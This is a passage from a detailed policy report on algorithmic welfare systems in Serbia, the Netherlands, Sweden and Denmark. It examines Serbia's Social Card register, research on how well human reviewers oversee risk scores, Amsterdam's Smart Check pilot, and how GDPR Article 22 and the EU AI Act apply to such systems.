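The ministry expected the register to give staff more time for people, because they would have fewer documents to collect. The social workers told Amnesty that the opposite had happened and that home visits had become less of a priority. The A 11 Initiative similarly argued that social workers' work had shifted from visits to dealing with notifications.

The extra workload can only be estimated roughly. In the first year, the register produced 106,838 notifications about further benefits that people might be entitled to. About 1,400 officials have access to the register, so this averages around 76 notifications per official, or three every two weeks. This modest average leaves out the notifications that can lead to people losing their assistance, and the 1,400 include officials in child and veterans' services. Many towns also joined later, so the offices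 that started first must have handled more than the average.

One social worker described a person who lived alone in a three-room house. The register showed too many rooms for one person, but two of them had no roof. She thought a home visit was essential in such cases. Staff at a Centre that has no time for visits will see only what is in the register.

The register also saves many applicants time because they no longer have to visit several offices for certificates, although some Centres still ask for the papers. The people who now have to visit these offices are mainly those who need a mistake in their records corrected, often after their payments have stopped.

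### The fall in the number of recipients

The number of people on social assistance has fallen sharply since the register started. The table combines figures from Amnesty International and the A 11 Initiative, including the Initiative's 2026 update. Most of these figures come from the ministry.

| Date | Recipients |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 244,160 |
| 2019 | 226,897 |
| February 2022 | 211,266 |
| End of 2022 | 182,773 |
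| August 2023 | about 176,000 |
| February 2024 | 168,307 |
| March 2025 | 152,982 |
| March 2026 | 150,226 |

The register can't have caused the whole drop, because the number was already falling before 2022. According to an official statement in the China-CEE Institute's *Weekly Briefing* (2024), the number did fall after the register was introduced, but the earlier decline is a reason not to interpret that drop in only one way.

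Between 2018 and February 2022, the number of recipients fell by about 4 percent a year. If that had continued for two more years, there would have been

211,266 × 0.96² ≈ 194,700

recipients in February 2024. The actual number was about 26,000 lower. Roughly three fifths of the fall in those two years therefore goes beyond the earlier trend. This estimate is fragile, since Amnesty cites another source with 268,000 recipients in 2018 and around 210,000 in 2020. On those figures, the number had dropped steeply and then levelled off before the law took effect.

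The timing suggests that the register played a part. The number of recipients fell by about 28,500 in the law's first ten months, almost as much as from 2018 to February 2022. Some of that drop may be seasonal, because people the law considers able to work get assistance for only nine months a year, and their three-month gaps don't all fall at the same time. Comparing February 2022 with February 2024 avoids this problem.

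Some of the people who lost assistance were probably not entitled to it. According to the official statement, social workers can now see property a person owns anywhere in Serbia, not just in their places of birth and residence. If someone lost assistance because they owned a second house in another town, the register would have been working as intended.

The ministry also told Amnesty that the decline reflected better living standards. Amnesty objected that about 7 percent of the population still lived in absolute poverty, a share that had hardly changed since 2015. This is a good objection, but it also shows that the number of recipients could fall without the register or a drop in poverty, as it did before 2022.

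The A 11 Initiative wrote in June 2026 that more than 60,000 people had lost their right to assistance under the law. That figure is the fall in the number of recipients between 2022 and 2026. It includes people who found work, moved away or died, and omits people who lost assistance but were replaced by new recipients. The number who lost assistance because of a notification could therefore be much lower than 60,000, or even higher.

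Serbia's ministry could settle much of this with data it should already have. Towns began using the register at different times, starting with several larger ones. If the ministry published the number of recipients by town and month, anyone could check whether the fall in each town began when its Centre started using the register. The ministry could also publish how many notifications led to a loss of benefits, a figure Amnesty requested but did not receive.

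In the year to March 2026, the number fell by 2,756, or less than 2 percent, which is slower than before the law. Most of the removals caused by the register may have happened in its first few years, or fewer people may be left who can lose their assistance.

### What 361 complaints mean

In the law's first two years, recipients affected by the register filed 361 complaints against the Centres' decisions. The A 11 Initiative called this trivial compared with the more than 100,000 notifications of suspected increases in income and property.

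That comparison may be wrong. Amnesty received a very similar number from the ministry, 106,838, but as a count of people learning that they might be entitled to *more* help. The register may have sent over 100,000 notifications of each kind. Or one organisation may have misunderstood the figure, in which case the 361 complaints should not be compared with it, because few people would complain about an offer of additional benefits.

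Comparing the complaints with the fall in the number of recipients is better, though still crude. The 361 complaints equal less than 1% of the fall in those two years. This would fit with the ministry's view that the data are accurate and that staff decide correctly, since people who had really exceeded a limit would have little reason to complain.

The A 11 Initiative believes people did not know their rights and had no lawyer to help them. Amnesty's interviews support this. Edna, a mother of six in Kraljevo, learned of the decision by phone but not how to appeal it, and she missed the deadline. Katarina said she never received a written decision. Several people said social workers had advised them to wait three months and reapply instead of appealing. Brane needed several weeks to prove that the Tax Administration had made a mistake, so even someone who knew the rules could have trouble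 gathering evidence in fifteen days.

The Kraljevo cases suggest another reason for the low number of complaints. If a family did sell scrap for more than the limit, an appeal would probably fail, however unfair the result. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the decisions were fair or that the records were correct.

Appeals have since become more frequent, and by spring 2026 the total had reached 1,818, according to The A 11 Initiative. If the two counts use the same definition, recipients filed about 1,450 appeals in the second two years, four times as many as in the first two, even though the number of recipients fell. More people may have learned that they could appeal, since the register is unlikely to have become four times worse. The share of appeals that succeeded would be far more informative than their number.

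### Does the register make aid fairer?

The ministry has argued that the register distributes aid more fairly, reduces fraud and helps assistance reach everyone who qualifies. Its best evidence is the 106,838 notifications about additional benefits, such as child benefit or free childcare. These notifications also contradict a heading in Amnesty's report that describes the system as "only tracking changes that can lead to the loss of assistance". Below the heading, Amnesty makes the narrower claim that the register prioritizes such changes.

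The number of notifications doesn't show how many people received assistance. The A 11 Initiative asked the ministry how many had received it through the register and got no answer.

Amnesty's objection is more convincing when applied to people who have already lost their assistance. The register stores their data for ten years in a "passive state" but no longer processes the data. If a man earns too much in May and nothing in June, the register can alert his social worker in May but not in June, and he has to apply again. The ministry said processing his data without a request would violate data protection law. That is a fair legal point, but the state could ask people when they first apply whether they want the register to keep checking.

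Many poor people are not in the register. Amnesty estimated that around 250,000 people in poverty receive no social assistance, largely because of the strict conditions. Asked about such people, the ministry told The A 11 Initiative that applying is "a right and an individual matter for citizens". The promise of finding those in need had made the Danish system look perfect in 2017, but a register that works only for people who apply can't fulfil it.

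### The World Bank's loan

The World Bank began helping Serbia develop the register in 2017. According to the ministry, Bank staff contributed to the concept, the technical specifications, the draft law and the introduction of the system. In 2021 the Bank lent Serbia €82.6 million for a wider programme of public sector and environmental reforms, and one of the loan's conditions was that Serbia adopt the Social Card Law.

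Amnesty asked the World Bank five times whether it had examined the risks to human rights, and had received no reply when it published its report in December 2023. In March 2024 the A 11 Initiative filed a complaint for six people, some of them Roma, with the Inspection Panel, the bank's complaints body. According to the Panel's *Public Sector Efficiency and Green Recovery DPL*, the bank's management replied in September 2024 that the alleged harm had nothing to do with the register or the law, and that the register had made social protection more efficient, fair, inclusive and transparent.

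This argument fits some complaints better than others. Katarina's family exceeded an income limit that was much older than the register, so the bank could argue that the limit harmed them rather than the register. The argument is harder to make for Brane, whose assistance stopped partly because the register passed on a false bank balance.

In November 2024 the World Bank's Inspection Panel recommended investigating whether the bank had done enough to find out if the register could wrongly exclude people, and whether appeals would be slow or hard to use. The bank's management then offered to take action instead. By December 2025 it had held workshops with civil society groups, most of them representing Roma, according to the Panel's *Board Approves Panel Recommendation Not to Investigate*. It had also supported training for the officials who supervise social workers, and produced research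 on social assistance in Serbia. The Panel withdrew its recommendation, and on 18 December 2025 the bank's board decided not to investigate.

The Panel judges whether the bank followed its own rules, and it dropped the matter because of what the bank had done since the complaint, so this outcome does not show that the register is sound. The training might still help. If social workers are afraid to contradict the register, it makes sense to start with their supervisors. But none of the listed measures corrects a false record or extends the fifteen-day limit for appeals.

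### The case before the Constitutional Court

The A 11 Initiative petitioned Serbia's Constitutional Court in April 2022, a month after the law took effect. It argued that the law conflicts with Serbian and international law. That November, Amnesty and seven other human rights organisations supported the petition with a legal opinion, which described the register as intrusive surveillance that threatened the right to equality.

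The privacy argument is that the state may interfere with people's private lives only as far as necessary, and the government has not explained why it needs so much data. The law allows officials to process data about anyone whose ties to an applicant have "an influence on the exercise of rights", without defining that phrase. Serbia's data protection commissioner independently raised much the same concerns. The office had commented on drafts of the law, and told Amnesty in 2023 that it had never received a valid explanation for the scale of the data collection. Nobody had asked it to assess the register since the law took effect. Serbia is not in the EU, but its data protection law largely follows the EU's and also requires authorities to collect no more data than they need.

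The argument about equality depends more on how the register works in practice. The ministry replied that the law treats Roma like everyone else and that the state may use "true and accurate data" to decide on benefits. Amnesty answered that equal rules can have unequal effects. Roma are more likely to make a living from scrap, to have old cars in their names and to lack up-to-date papers, so the register is more likely to find a discrepancy. This is plausible, and the interviews illustrate it, but the ministry hasn't published how many of the people the register flags are Roma. Exact numbers would make the case much stronger, though a court could find the effect discriminatory without them.

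The critics disagree about what should happen to the register and how it works. The A 11 Initiative wants parliament to repeal the law. Sesar said that Amnesty wanted the government to pause the register until it had assessed the risks and introduced safeguards, not to scrap it. The A 11 Initiative writes that an algorithm increasingly makes the decisions and that benefits are ended automatically. Sesar's description fits the evidence better. She called the system rudimentary and said that social workers have the final say in theory but tend to defer to it in practice.

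If the court struck down the law, people who lost assistance would not automatically get it back. The income and property limits are in a separate law, so Katarina's husband would still earn too much on paper. But social workers would no longer have a single source of data that the ministry treats as authoritative, and they might again have some discretion to decide whether a family's scrap money or unregistered sale of a car mattered.

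In June 2026, more than four years after the petition, the court had still not ruled and Centres were still applying the law. The court does deal with welfare law. According to the A 11 Initiative, it had reviewed the law on financial support for families with children more often than any other regulation in the previous six years. It is uncertain whether the court took up the Social Card in the second half of 2026.

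## What reviewers can and cannot correct

Försäkringskassan and other authorities relied on the argument that a human always makes the final decision. That argument is strongest if investigators make no mistakes and clear everyone the software wrongly flagged. The invented groups A and B can be used to count what would still go wrong in that case.

Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, including 100 who have something wrong with their claims. The software flags 150 people in group A but only 75 in group B, and a perfect reviewer investigates everyone it flags.

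| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 150 | 75 |
| Investigated and cleared | 90 | 45 |
| Mistake found and corrected | 60 | 30 |
| Mistake never found | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong decisions about flagged people | 0 | 0 |

If the agency had cut benefits because of a flag alone, 135 people would have lost money they were entitled to. The reviewer prevents all of these errors, but can't undo the weeks those 135 people spent waiting for a payment or collecting bank statements. Group A has twice as many of these people.

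The reviewer also cannot correct mistakes the software missed. In group B, 70 people keep money they should not have received, compared with 40 in group A. If each mistake led to a €1,000 overpayment, group A would repay €60,000 and group B €30,000, although both groups made the same number of mistakes. The agency's files would show twice as many breaches in group A, and a model trained on such files, as Rotterdam's was, could wrongly rate group A as higher risk.

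Reviewing files before anyone contacts the claimants could spare people who have made no mistakes. If the reviewer could recognise every false positive from the file, the agency would investigate only the 60 people in group A and the 30 in group B who had made mistakes. Danish staff do this imperfectly when they drop listed cases without opening them. The agency would still miss 40 mistakes in group A and 70 in group B. To find those, it would have to check a random sample of the people the software had not flagged. It would find a mistake in about 5 of every 100 such people in group A and 8 of every 100 in group B, and could see from this that it had been scrutinising group A too heavily.

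### When reviewers make mistakes too

Real reviewers sometimes uphold a false flag. If they upheld 20 percent of the false flags in each group, 18 people in group A and 9 in group B would wrongly lose money. The reviewers would be treating both groups alike, but the software's imbalance would carry over into their decisions.

If the reviewers were also more suspicious of group A, the two problems would multiply. Suppose they upheld 40 percent of the false flags in group A and 20 percent in group B. They would then make 36 wrong decisions in group A and 9 in group B, a ratio of four to one, even though the software flagged only twice as many people in group A. It therefore matters both whether reviewers follow recommendations too readily and whether they do so more for some people than for others.

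Researchers call the second tendency selective adherence, which means accepting advice more easily when it fits a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, argue that research on such biases must also consider the organisations where officials work. They have tested automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert.

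| Participants | Automation bias | Selective adherence |
|---|---|---|
| 605 people | Not found | Not tested |
| 904 people | Not found | Found |
| 1,345 civil servants | Not found | Not found |

The 904 participants in the experiment were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether an algorithm or an expert had made the prediction.

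The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal had become a major political issue. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made participants more alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have recognised what the experiment was about and answered carefully. In either case, officials who have heard less about the dangers of such systems might do worse.

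The lack of automation bias means only that participants did not trust the algorithm more than a human expert. They could have followed both too readily. A caseworker who trusted the software no more than a colleague could still accept a mistaken score for Ana, the invented single mother whose brother is still registered at her address.

### Professionals and a discriminatory model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In the summer of 2023, they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who make hiring or lending decisions.

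The researchers asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could keep or return money someone had lent them. They then trained models to predict how well a person would do. Each professional saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

A group of 460 professionals decided without advice. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals this and warned that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

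The warning did not prevent discrimination. Professionals without advice favoured women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The generic model also led professionals to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

Yet the professionals ignored much of the advice. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals showed more algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, than automation bias. A reviewer can evidently reject a large share of a model's recommendations and still discriminate by following the rest.

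The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well. The second is less certain, because the professionals probably discriminated much less than the generic model would have on its own. But they rejected good advice along with the bad, and earned no more than colleagues who received no advice.

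Thirteen of the professionals later discussed their choices with the researchers. They tended to put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

### What these experiments leave out

The participants in these experiments saw a recommendation and then made a choice. The results therefore don't apply directly to Rotterdam's income consultants, who probably didn't know who had a high score, or to Swedish control investigators, who received the highest scorers as suspected fraud cases.

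Laboratory results may underestimate what a good investigator can do. A participant who doubts a recommendation has only the information on the screen, while a Danish or Swedish investigator can phone the claimant, ask for a lease or check with an employer.

In Serbia, by contrast, the experiments could overestimate how well social workers correct errors, because some social workers there said they followed the register for fear of punishment. Participants in an online experiment do not risk their jobs by rejecting the computer's advice. A social worker who does well in such an experiment might therefore still stop a family's assistance because of a false record.

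### Officials who use scores at work

Field studies avoid some of these problems. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) examines a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score for each report when deciding whether to investigate it. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

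The best evidence that human review can work comes from hotline staff, and it concerns selection, where a correction can spare a family an investigation. But hotline staff hear from callers, which gives them information the score doesn't include. The Rotterdam officials who reviewed a list of scores alone had much less information.

The study also reviews earlier research, which found that time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely too much on a system, while having to answer to others for a decision can reduce automation bias. But in the Serbian case, accountability may make social workers follow the register more closely if they answer to a ministry that treats it as authoritative.

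Evidence from policing and the courts is less encouraging. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes police officers in London who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. More overrides therefore do not necessarily mean better review.

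None of these studies involved welfare fraud investigators, but they suggest that the result of a review depends heavily on what reviewers know and what their organisation expects of them. Both varied widely among the four cases.

### Green's objection to relying on oversight

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that most of the evidence shows that people do this oversight poorly. Agencies adopt algorithms because they expect better predictions than their staff make, and then ask the same staff to notice when a prediction is wrong, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves.

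His more original argument is that such oversight can do harm by making a bad tool acceptable. Politicians and the public may worry less about errors if they hear that a person checks every result. An agency can praise the algorithm's precision when introducing it and point to the human reviewer when someone criticises it. Austria's employment service, for instance, promoted its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but also called it just a "second opinion".

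Oversight can also shift blame from a system to the people who review its results. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation rather than the technology. The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Serbia's labour ministry similarly blamed a social worker, not the data, in Mirjana's case. The ministry may have been right about her case, but social workers did not choose the register or decide how much staff should trust it.

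Green argues that even excellent oversight would have this effect. If reviewers corrected every error, critics would find it harder to object to a tool that was unjust for other reasons, such as the surveillance it required. In the example above, the agency with the perfect reviewer could truthfully say that nobody had wrongly lost a benefit because of a flag, while people in group A still faced twice as many investigations.

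It is uncertain how far citing human review protects scoring models from criticism in practice, but it seems to delay criticism more than prevent it. Rotterdam's auditors criticised the city's model despite human review, and Sweden's Försäkringskassan eventually withdrew its own. But Försäkringskassan had used its model for twelve years, and it kept citing the human decision in its defence after its inspectorate had criticised the selection. Denmark's authority still uses this defence.

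Any other safeguard, such as a bias test or an ethics committee, could give the same false comfort as human review. It is often sensible to improve a weak safeguard, and Green does not want governments to remove human review. Before they use an algorithm, he wants them to justify in writing why it is suitable, show by experiment that staff can oversee it, and obtain public approval. He also thinks officials should rely less on algorithms when decisions require more discretion or the algorithm is less trustworthy.

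By that standard, Serbia's fixed income limits may be suitable for automation because they leave little need for discretion. Social workers should still be able to reject a register record until the ministry can show how often its records are wrong, because the register listed bank accounts that people said they did not have.

### Information, time and authority

Agencies could make review considerably better than it was in the four cases, most obviously by telling staff which facts led to a flag so that they can check them.

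An explanation can also mislead. According to Green, several studies found that explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even though they received an explanation and used the system for several rounds. Showing investigators a fact they can check, such as an address and the date someone registered it, would probably help more than showing them a chart of how much each variable contributed to the score.

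In some experiments, people made better use of an algorithm if they had to form a preliminary opinion before seeing its suggestion. An agency could let officials assess a file before showing them the flag and the reasons for it. This would keep some of the protection Rotterdam gained by hiding scores from its consultants, while letting staff report a wrong address or misleading note that led to a flag.

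Giving reviewers enough time is harder because it costs money. A social worker may need only a minute to accept a notification about too many rooms, but half a day to disprove it if that means visiting the house to confirm that its roof is missing. If managers count only completed cases, staff who check carefully will look slow.

Authority means that an official can reject a flag or a record without fear of punishment. The Allegheny study suggests that requiring a supervisor's approval need not prevent this. An agency could ask officials for a short written reason whether they reject or uphold a flag, so that following the software is not always less work.

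Training can reduce automation bias but, according to Green, cannot eliminate it. Staff will have difficulty learning from their mistakes unless they know how their cases ended, including on appeal. An agency could test its reviewers by mixing into their caseload cases that it had already examined thoroughly and found to be correct, much as Rotterdam mixed in random cases to test its model.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

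Better review does not change whom the software selects. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes one city's attempt to make selection itself fairer. In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to the investigations department. More than half of those investigations find no evidence of wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the caseworker's first screening so that the city could investigate fewer people and find more errors. The city expected it to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

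The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose scores are relatively easy to explain. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

Officials had to decide what fairness meant. The percentages in the table describe the original model and come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

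| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |

(The rates are high because the data contained far more problem cases than ordinary applications do. Caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people.)

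The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the share of wrong flags, but harder on people without Dutch nationality by the other three measures. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it decided to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. A perfect reviewer could not remove this burden in the example with groups A and B.

The city also tested its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model, and found that they were biased too. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality.

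To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to applications from people with a non-Western nationality that had deserved investigation, and more weight to those that had not. They did the opposite for people with a Western nationality. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this disparity grew after the change.

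Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain postcodes. The Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients, asked the city to stop altogether. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate.

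The city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was hardly better than they were at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which the city could easily have corrected. The bias would have been harder to fix. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

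Some of this reversal may have been chance. In an invented example, if the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, women would have been wrongly flagged about 22 percent more often, but a difference at least that large would occur about 15 percent of the time without any real bias. The city could not rule out discrimination and did not want to keep testing on people the results might harm.

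Accounts differ on how directly the pilot compared the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center story says that a human reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old selection process, making a comparison impossible. According to the City of Amsterdam's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, an enforcement employee checked whether each application deserved the label the model had given it. This likely explains the difference, since a person did review the applications, but apparently after the model had labelled them, and so did not select them independently. The comparison with caseworkers must then rest on their earlier results.

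If employees checked both labels, as the entry suggests, they could also find mistakes among people the model had not flagged. That would make the pilot's review more informative than review in Rotterdam or Denmark, where staff worked from lists of people already selected. But employees would have had to look at every application, which saves little work compared with the old method.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

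Amsterdam's caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although the city's own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that returning to the old process was also a decision, with biases of its own. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

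## What the law requires of human review

Two EU laws cover officials who act on a computer's output. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates certain risky systems even if a person makes every decision. An agency can avoid the GDPR's restriction by having a person properly review each case, but this doesn't exempt it from the AI Act. Both laws apply in the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark. Serbia is outside the EU and has its own data protection law.

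### Decisions that a computer makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It expressly covers profiling, which means using software to evaluate things such as a person's reliability, behaviour or location from their data. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats the article as a ban, so an agency can break it even if nobody complains. A country can permit such decisions by law, but that law must also protect the people concerned.

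Ending somebody's benefit clearly has a legal effect, but in all four places a person makes that decision, at least formally. Selecting people for investigation is a harder case, because software may do it alone but a flag doesn't change anyone's legal rights. Selection falls under Article 22 only if it counts as a decision and affects people significantly.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan and passes the scores to banks and other firms. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not say which facts it had used or how much each one counted. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

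In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating such a score can itself be an automated decision if others draw "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

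Denmark has a similar gap. Municipal investigators receive the Joint Data Unit's flags without details of how the models work, so they may be unable to tell a person why she is under investigation. In Sweden, people with the highest scores were automatically referred to control investigators, so the score had even more influence over who faced a fraud investigation than SCHUFA's had over who got a loan.

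People with a low SCHUFA score were nearly always refused the loan, but people flagged for welfare fraud often lose no money in the end. In the three Danish checks with figures for 2023, about 29 percent of opened cases led to a stopped or reduced benefit. In Rotterdam's trial, 40 percent of high scorers lost their benefit or had to pay money back. These figures are a good reason not to treat a flag as a decision about the benefit. A flag could still be a decision to investigate, in which case whether the law applies would depend on whether an investigation affects the person significantly enough.

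Since the ruling, Dutch lawyers have argued about whether automated selection falls under Article 22. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025) summarises the dispute. The lawyer who advises the Dutch government thought that it probably could. The legal scholar Çapkurt argued that it may when officials look into the facts only because an algorithm prompted them to. Three other authors saw merit in both readings but thought the case law better supported treating selection as a decision, if it affects people significantly. In July 2025, ministers told the Tweede Kamer (2025) that the norms were not yet settled.

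### When an investigation is significant

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, takes a narrower view in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), written at the request of the minister responsible for taxes. In its view, an ordinary check does not normally affect a person significantly, even if it takes them time and effort. A higher chance that officials will find a mistake is not significant either, because anyone who applies for money from the state can expect checks. This supports Försäkringskassan's position that an investigation is not a disadvantage.

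But the authority also lists effects that could be significant:

- an unannounced home visit that follows only from automated selection
- a risk label that officials keep for a long time or share with other authorities
- repeated intrusive investigations because of an earlier selection
- a substantially higher chance of investigation for certain groups, if it is structural and serious enough

The legal test is whether this kind of decision could affect people significantly, not whether it did in a particular case. Försäkringskassan therefore couldn't defend itself by pointing to parents who never noticed that they were under investigation.

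Repeat investigations are the biggest problem for Rotterdam because, at least in the 2017 version of its model, an investigation that cleared someone could make that person more likely to be investigated again.

The comparison with taxes is misleading for Sweden. The authority wrote that a late tax assessment does not affect people significantly, but some Swedish families couldn't afford essentials while they waited for their allowance. The model also flagged people with a foreign background about 2.5 times as often as others. Still, if they made up between a fifth and a third of applicants, their chance of being flagged was only about 1 percent a year. A court might find that chance too small to matter, or it might consider only the burden on the people the model flagged.

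The test is hard to apply to Denmark without knowing how often the same people reappear on the lists. Udbetaling Danmark overwrites its records of high-risk cases, which helps prevent a lasting label. But it runs the models every month, and a widow in a seven-room house will look just as unusual the next month. A letter asking for a copy of a lease is probably not significant, but a long inquiry into whether two friends are a couple might be.

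### What makes human intervention meaningful

Article 22 does not apply to a decision, even a significant one, if a person intervenes meaningfully before it takes effect. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2018 guidelines that this person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, added detail in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an attachment to a letter to the Dutch tax authority. The reviewer needs all the relevant information, including what the person concerned can add. The reviewer must also understand at least roughly how the software reached its result, and be able and willing to go against it. If time pressure or a confusing system hinders the review, the decision may still count as solely automated.

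The table compares these criteria with the evidence from the four systems.

| Reviewers | Could get the relevant facts | Understood the flag | Could disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam's income consultants | Yes, at the interview | No, and they probably didn't know about it | Could clear the claim but not correct the flag |
| Swedish control investigators | Yes, with wide powers to ask questions | Unclear | Yes |
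| Danish investigators | Yes, once they opened a case | Municipal staff received no details of the models | Yes, ATP's team dropped 40 percent of listed cases |
| Serbian social workers | Sometimes, but home visits became less of a priority | Could see the discrepancy but not always its source | Some said the software or fear of punishment prevented it |

Rotterdam hid the scores from its consultants, which protected them from automation bias. Under the Dutch authority's criteria, however, a reviewer who doesn't know how the selection works can't judge whether it was justified. Çapkurt objected that the authority focuses too much on what the official knows, while the CJEU was concerned with how strongly the score influences what the official does. For the decision about the benefit, Çapkurt's test seems better, because a score can't influence a consultant who doesn't know about it.

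Neither test supports Rotterdam's selection process, because the staff who removed names before the invitations went out did not see the reasons for the scores. The city could have addressed both concerns by having one official review the reasons for a flag and another, who did not know about the flag, conduct the interview.

The Dutch authority's draft guidance also proposed two ways of testing reviewers, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. Organisations could count how often a reviewer rejects the algorithm's result, as a starting point for further investigation, and deliberately feed in misleading data to see whether reviewers notice. The draft warned organisations not to make the reviewer responsible for the whole process. Serbia's ministry came close to doing this when it called the decision a social worker's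 "autonomous responsibility" while treating the register as authoritative.

Agencies do not always know whether they have a meaningful reviewer. The Dutch tax authority told the regulator that a person was involved in more than three quarters of its 100-plus selection tools, that no person was involved in nearly 15 percent, and that it did not know about the rest. For over half of the tools, the selection criteria came from general experience or nobody had recorded where they came from. Many of the public bodies that Drouen and colleagues interviewed saw no connection between selecting a case and assessing it. Rotterdam and Försäkringskassan defended themselves in the same way.

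Even when reviewers are good, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects agencies to justify each selection criterion, check regularly for discrimination, and show that risk selection finds more violations than random checks alone. Rotterdam and Sweden had random samples that made this comparison possible, but Udbetaling Danmark has not published one.

### The AI Act's high-risk category

The AI Act places its strictest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists these systems by purpose. The list includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

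Fraud scoring of benefit recipients is probably high-risk under the Act. According to the Act's preamble, the category also concerns whether recipients are legitimately entitled to a benefit, which is close to what these models estimate. Lawmakers also exempted the detection of financial fraud from the neighbouring category of credit scoring, but wrote no such exemption for benefits. An agency could still argue that a fraud score falls outside the category because it only suggests whom to check, so the courts may have to settle the matter.

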